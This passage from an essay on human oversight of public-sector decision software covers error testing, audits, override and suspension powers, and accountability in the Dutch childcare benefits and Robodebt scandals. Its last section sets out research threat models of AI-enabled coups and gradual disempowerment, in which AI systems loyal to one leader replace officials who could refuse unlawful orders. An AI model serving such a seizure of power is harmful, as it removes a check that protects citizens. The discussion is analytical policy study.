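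Managers can measure vigilance directly by mixing cases with known errors into the workload. Five such cases a day would take an official ten minutes and add up to 100 in 20 working days. If the official caught 60, the agency could estimate a catch rate of 60 percent, give or take about ten points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking this rate over time and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. That comparison can reveal missed errors even without test cases. If a tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and officials change 0.6 percent of its results, as Polish job centre clerks did, they are correcting at most about one error in eight.

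Allegheny's faulty scores were an accidental test of this kind, but they involved real families. A deliberate test should use invented people, with files realistic enough that staff cannot tell they are invented. Some of the planted errors should be subtle, because staff could catch every obvious one, such as a birth date in the future, and still miss a subtle error about someone's income.

Random audits check real decisions after officials have made them. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend auditing cases where officials agreed with the AI, and requiring officials to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If 5 percent of an official's agreements are wrong, a careful audit of 60 of them has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

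More auditing is not always better. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates an operation in which software may handle transactions alone only where recent audits show it is reliable enough.

| Share of automated cases audited | Share of all cases needing human review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Auditing at a rate of 5 percent produced too little evidence, so people had to keep handling more transactions themselves. Above 10 percent, audits took more time than they saved. The best rate would differ elsewhere. An operation that eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent has an advantage over a detention office, which never learns whether the people it held would have absconded. An auditor at the detention office can check whether the file supports the official's reasons, but not whether the prediction was right.

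An agency can also limit what the software may do without an official. In describing *AllotNet*, a model for allocating humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) proposes that a system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone. Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic data and reports no trial of the rule. The rule would work well where people get what they asked for if nobody reviews their case, as with the EU's automatic travel authorisations.

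Human review protects people much less when there is too little money to help every applicant. Suppose 1,000 households apply for aid, there is enough for 300, and staff review the 400 ranked highest by the software. Staff reject 100 and help 300. The other 600 get nothing without any official reading their applications, even though the software has not rejected anyone. Some of them may be eligible, because rankings can be poor. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that ranked households using mobile phone data and, in a rural evaluation, missed 53 percent of those eligible. An aid agency could let local staff add families they know to be in need.

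### Overriding a case and changing the tool

All of these designs help officials correct individual recommendations, but some faults are in the tool's settings. Gaube and colleagues use a hospital example to distinguish the power to correct a single result from the power to limit the tool's use. A radiologist who finds a mistake can correct one patient's report, while a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected conditions and a governance committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. Public administration divides these powers in much the same way.

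| Power | What it changes | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Override a recommendation | One person's case | The frontline official, sometimes with a supervisor's approval |
| Suspend the tool | Every case until it resumes | The head of the agency or a responsible politician, such as Amsterdam's alderman |
| Change a threshold or an input | Every later case | Headquarters staff, or the supplier if only it can edit the software |
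| Restrict or ban the tool | Every case, and often other agencies too | A legislature, court or regulator |

Caseworkers cannot fix a bad threshold by overriding individual cases. In the earlier example of a model that estimates the chance of a serious error in a benefit claim, lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 percent added 1,000 people to the list for investigation, of whom 140 had bad claims. Suppose 20 percent was the right threshold, and a caseworker opens the file of someone with a score of 14 percent. Nothing in the file is wrong, and the estimate is accurate, since about one in seven of these claims contains a serious error. The mistake was deciding that a 14 percent chance justifies an investigation, and the caseworker cannot discover that by reading the file, however carefully.

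The caseworker could refuse to investigate anyone who scores below 20 percent, but that policy would cover only their own cases, and a colleague who accepted the new threshold would investigate an identical claimant. If staff rejected 30 percent of the 1,000 added flags, 700 people would still face an investigation, and which 700 would depend partly on who opened their files. To reverse the change completely, staff would have to reject every added flag in this set of claims and again in the next, whereas headquarters could reverse it once by changing the threshold.

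If the threshold is too high, the missed claims never reach a caseworker at all.

A single caseworker would also struggle to see that the threshold is wrong. In 50 of the added files, they would expect about seven bad claims but might easily find four or ten. Someone who pools the whole office's results can see the pattern, which is why Gaube and colleagues want a separate layer of oversight for aggregate data. They also want frontline overseers to be able to report problems to that layer.

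Overrides reflect officials' preferences as well as their knowledge. ICE's headquarters responded to its officers' overrides by making the tool harsher. An agency that uses overrides to revise its software should therefore check a sample of them against the case files first. It could also decide in advance to suspend the tool if staff catch fewer than half of the errors planted to test them, so that managers don't have to choose between admitting a problem and meeting a target.

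### A right for residents to stop a system

The people affected by a decision usually hold none of these powers. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that writing on human oversight usually focuses more on the professional who uses the software than on whether the person being judged can question the judgement.

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes giving residents some authority to override automated power grids, public buildings and traffic lights. An engineer on duty could stop a system for up to four hours if it posed an immediate danger. A designated city official could pause it for up to 72 hours if its effects on fairness, accessibility or service crossed an agreed limit. A standing civic board that includes community representatives could suspend it for up to 30 days if it caused serious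 and persistent harm, and demand a plan to reduce the harm.

One measure that can trigger a pause is a disparity ratio. For electricity cuts, this is the share of its demand that a protected group loses, divided by the share that everyone else loses. Mushkani suggests 1.2 as an illustrative limit. In a simulated power shortage, the original controller cut 76.5 megawatt-hours, including 49.7 from customers with medical or accessibility needs, giving a ratio of 5.61. After an override, the total cut was the same, but those customers lost 14.2 megawatt-hours and the ratio fell to 0.69. In a traffic-light simulation, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds.

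These results show what the replacement rules would achieve, but not whether a civic board would use its power well. The electricity simulation started with a controller that disadvantaged the protected group, then switched to a rule that capped the disparity. Residents also act only through the board's community members, so someone who keeps missing the green light still has to persuade others. A city could require the board to meet whenever a set number of residents complain.

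Mushkani's scheme requires the city to test a safe fallback, such as fixed timings for traffic lights, before it launches a system. A benefits office can have one too, since caseworkers can keep assessing claims without a fraud model, as they did during Amsterdam's pilot. A safe fallback is much harder to find for detention. If New Yorkers had been able to pause ICE's tool in 2018, the decisions would have gone to supervisors who were already detaining nearly every low-risk person the tool referred to them.

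## Who answers for a recommended decision, and who can refuse

A New Yorker whom ICE wrongly detained in 2018 could not pause the agency's tool, but might still have wanted someone to answer for the detention. The officer could have pointed to the tool's recommendation, the supervisor could have pointed to what headquarters wanted, and headquarters could have replied that the supervisor had the power to decide.

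Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability is harder to arrange when software recommends decisions, because several people then share the actor's role.

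### Many hands and the nearest human

Suppose a fraud model flags an honest claimant, and the benefits office stops her payments for two months. Five people contributed to the error, and each has a defence that could be true.

| Person | Contribution | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Stopped the payments | The score was high and I had two minutes for the file |
| Manager | Set the caseload | Staff were free to reject any score |
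| Designer | Chose the data and the threshold | The agency approved both |
| Supplier's director | Sold and maintained the model | The contract left every decision to the agency |
| Minister | Approved the budget | The department told me the system was lawful |

So many people contribute to a public decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. The problem is older than decision-support software, but the software adds designers and suppliers, whom parliaments rarely question, and gives officials a recommendation to cite in their own defence.

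According to Bovens, a forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or all its members equally, or each person according to what they did. Judging each person separately is the fairest but requires the most evidence. Fining a ministry is much simpler, but taxpayers pay the fine.

The public may instead blame whoever was closest to the mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several famous accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC puts it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Reports concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation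 had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gives the idea some support. Participants read about fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. In the benefits office, the caseworker would be the one at risk of being blamed, and Green fears that human oversight policies increase that risk. But caseworkers did not take most of the blame in either of the two best-known welfare scandals involving software.

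### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of errors, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the model used nationality as a predictor. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

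An official could clear a flagged application. But if something was wrong with it, the authority's reading of the law at the time did not let the official reduce the amount the family had to repay. Suppose a family received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000, but could prove paying only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share. The authority would reclaim all €10,000. A proportionate calculation would have reclaimed about €417, because the family could prove almost 96 percent of the costs.

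The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted the harsh reading of the statute for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the statute let the authority reclaim a proportionate amount. The law had therefore always given the authority discretion that would have prevented much of the harm, though the authority and the courts had denied this.

The model selected only some of the victims. Others came under suspicion because a team investigating childcare agencies treated the parents who used a suspect agency as suspects. In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of 232 families linked to one agency, and the national ombudsman criticised this in 2017. A model without nationality data would have discriminated less, but the families it flagged would still have faced ruinous demands.

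Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in a March 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and she had no power to stop the recoveries. The public did not learn of the memo until years later.

In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the following month, but an election was already due in March. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he later formed another government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority, another public body, €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

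The Dutch response therefore relied mostly on collective responsibility, which acknowledged how many people had failed but had few consequences for most of them. A second parliamentary inquiry criticised all three branches of government again in 2024. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, who could each receive at least €30,000, and it was still assessing claims for larger losses. Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation in December 2024.

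### Robodebt

Australia's automated Robodebt scheme demanded money from current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated it. The software compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and people were told to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the entire year.

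The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, but the software used average income over the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then lost the job and claimed them for the other 13 fortnights. The student owes nothing, but the average over the year is A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software would find an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and demand A$2,600, often with a 10 percent penalty.

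Robodebt was designed to have no official involved in most cases, so it was not decision support in the strict sense. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and could require employers to say when they had paid someone. In late 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. The plan was to examine 866,857 discrepancies, but the department could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. Investigating them all that way would have taken at least 28 years, so the promised savings depended on leaving officers out.

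The software was simple. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission described it as a set of rigid business rules that would stay in place until somebody changed them. Staff had also run a manual version in 2015, in which they raised debts from the same tax data if people did not respond. The unlawful rule would have produced wrong debts even without a computer, though far fewer.

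The rule survived because of how officials handled the law. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. But the proposal that reached cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) blames a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure on staff and "profound ignorance of social security law" in the branch that designed the scheme. It concludes that, with competent independent legal advice, cabinet would very probably have approved the scheme only with a change in the law, if at all.

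### Warnings without the power to stop it

Frontline staff saw the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, in February 2017. Campbell had told staff that the way they assessed income had not changed, and Taylor replied that somebody was misleading Campbell, according to The Canberra Times. Senior officials met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. Another employee, Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions, could find no rationale for the debts in the system. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that managers told staff "over and over" that the system was working as intended.

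Outside bodies did little better. Like a caseworker's overrides, a tribunal's rulings changed individual cases but not the rule. The tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and did not appeal, but it kept using averages for everyone else. Few people noticed because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

The ombudsman investigated in 2017 and asked for the department's legal advice. Social Services eventually handed over the 2014 warning, with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the system was lawful, and ministers cited the report as proof of this for two years. In Bovens's terms, the ombudsman was a forum that could question Social Services and pass judgement on it, but Social Services had given it a false account.

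Two people with debts took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The first case prompted the government to consult its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who said in September that income averages could not prove a debt unless other evidence showed a steady income. The scheme ended that November. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

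### Who answered for Robodebt

Australia went much further than the Netherlands in judging individuals. The Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice.

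The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined to investigate in 2024. It declined partly because it could not impose a sanction, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. The official who supervises the anti-corruption body then found that its commissioner had committed misconduct by not withdrawing fully from that decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*. A deputy began an investigation in April 2025.

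Her report, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two retired officials. Mark Withnell of Human Services had misled colleagues at Social Services about averaging while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had misled the ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the other evidence was too weak.

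The anti-corruption investigation cleared Campbell and Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as minister for social services and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had thought that Morrison should have asked why his department no longer believed the law had to change. The anti-corruption investigators considered this unrealistic. The proposal was one of 51 in his budget submission, and the cabinet's spending committee was meeting for four to six hours at a time. Ministers treated a department's signature as a guarantee. The investigators thought that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood how the scheme complied with the law.

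Morrison had so little time to check that he was in much the same position as the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. According to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*, he welcomed the finding that ministers must be able to rely on their departments. But the investigators were looking for dishonesty, and clearing him of that does not show that he supervised his department well. Unlike an officer with two minutes per file, a minister can also change what must accompany a proposal before approving it.

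The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, and say whether the government's own solicitor agrees with it. The government told the investigators in February 2026 that it had made these changes. It had accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the recommendations it counted, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. But the commission had asked it only to consider a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation.

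Neither scandal fits the idea of a moral crumple zone well, because investigators mostly blamed people far above the caseworkers. Large national inquiries may be unusual in this, since they have the time and legal powers to trace a decision upwards. A manager dealing with one wrongly refused claim may just reprimand the person who signed the letter. In both countries, the parents and welfare recipients were the people closest to the system, and for years they had to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

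The problem of many hands describes the Australian case much better. Australia took nearly three years after the Royal Commission to finish judging six people, which led to two findings of corruption and no prosecutions.

### Whether an algorithm's advice deflects blame

Albright believes that Kentucky's judges expected a recommendation to protect them from blame. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the public would blame them less. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy describe two survey experiments with three representative American samples. Participants read about a judge who had followed or rejected advice. They did not generally blame the judge less for following an algorithm's advice or more for rejecting it, and the effect of that advice did not differ significantly from that of advice from other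 sources. Participants who thought the judge had abdicated responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm assigned more blame.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found the opposite in a laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022). Participants could punish a person who had delegated a task that ended up harming someone else. They punished the person less when the task had been delegated to a machine than when it had been delegated to another human.

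The two results are compatible if people care about who made the final decision. The judges still decided, whereas the people in the laboratory had handed the task over. If so, a recommendation would offer an official little protection from public blame, and full automation would offer more. Two experiments are not much evidence for this, and neither covered a minister who chose a system and never saw a case. Judges may also act on a fear of blame that the public would not assign.

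### The case for central control

Blaming ministers for what officials do is fair only if officials carry out ministers' decisions. In 2012, the year before he became Australia's prime minister, Tony Abbott similarly argued that the more authoritatively a government speaks to its public service, the more likely officials are to follow the spirit and letter of its policy. Software is a very authoritative way to speak to officials because every office then applies the same rule. Voters can remove a government that chose a bad rule, a power they don't have over caseworkers.

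There is good evidence from early Dutch student grants, property valuations in Dakar and Boston housing projects that frontline discretion can be unfair. Once someone establishes that a central rule is wrong, it is also easier to correct than the separate habits of thousands of caseworkers, which no single ruling could undo. In Australia, one legal opinion on averaging led the government to cancel or refund debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

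Robodebt happened partly because officials were too eager to please ministers. ANU Policy Brief's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* calls this "over-responsiveness" and attributes the diagnosis to the Royal Commission. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, told the inquiry that the public service had become excessively responsive to the government. He partly blames the five-year terms of agency heads, who once held permanent posts and could give unwelcome advice more safely.

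Supporters of central control can reply that obeying a minister is not the same as obeying the legislature. Australia's elected parliament had told officials to use people's actual fortnightly income, so Taylor was defending its decision against her own department. This reply upholds the principle of central control, but it implies that a minister's control over software is democratic only if the software follows the statute and someone outside the department can check that it does.

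### Refusal as a check on power

Some researchers who study advanced AI value officials' discretion for a different reason, which is that officials can refuse unlawful orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and that these people can resign, stall or warn others. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do the same work, that leader would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. A small group could then seize power even in an established democracy.

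*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a similar worry that doesn't involve a coup. States serve their citizens partly because voters demand it and partly because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the administration. As AI takes over these roles, governments have less reason to consider what people want, and people lose the means to resist. This could happen without anyone planning it, for example if each agency replaces staff because software is cheaper.

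Part of the argument is that an unlawful order is more likely to be reported when more people are needed to carry it out. Suppose an order needs 200 officers, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it to a court or a newspaper. If they act independently, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one will report it. If three engineers can achieve the same result by editing a program, the chance falls to about 3 percent under the same assumptions. ICE's removal of "release" from its detention tool shows how few people such an edit might involve.

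A recent example suggests that reluctant officials can matter a great deal. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, where lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

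Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and hacking. A tool that scores benefit claims has no such abilities, and an agency that uses it still employs caseworkers. The argument applies to recommendation systems only to the extent that they reduce the number of people who must knowingly cooperate. Triage does this when it approves or rejects most cases before an official sees them.

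Whether a refusal is right also depends on the judgement of the person refusing. ICE officers rejected most of the Obama administration tool's recommendations to release people. In a more favourable example from Texas, El Paso County cited a federal law when it declined to cancel the registrations of voters whom SAVE had flagged. Unlike the ICE officers, the county had a legal reason that a court could examine.

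The strongest evidence against relying on refusal is that officials often comply. Many Australian staff objected to Robodebt, but it still ran for four years. Melissa Donnelly, who leads their union, said that managers ignored or silenced them and sometimes threatened them. The 200 officers in the example would not act independently if they all feared the same manager. But Robodebt also supports the case for keeping officials involved. Under the old procedure, an officer who distrusted an average could telephone the employer. Once the process moved online, most debts did not need an officer's cooperation, so officers had few chances to refuse.

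Alternatively, the software itself could refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems not to assist with coups. This could work better than relying on frightened employees, but only if the people giving the orders cannot change the software.

German law protects objections without letting each official choose which policies to follow. Civil servants who doubt that an order is lawful must tell their superior and, if that superior upholds it, the next one up. If the second superior also upholds the order, they normally have to obey, but they are no longer responsible for its lawfulness and can ask for the confirmation in writing. They do not have to obey if the act would be a crime or violate human dignity.

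A government could extend this procedure to the rules in its software. Taylor could then have demanded a signed statement that averaging was lawful, and later investigators would have known from the signature whom to question first. The procedure would still depend on staff like Taylor who see enough cases to notice that a rule is wrong.
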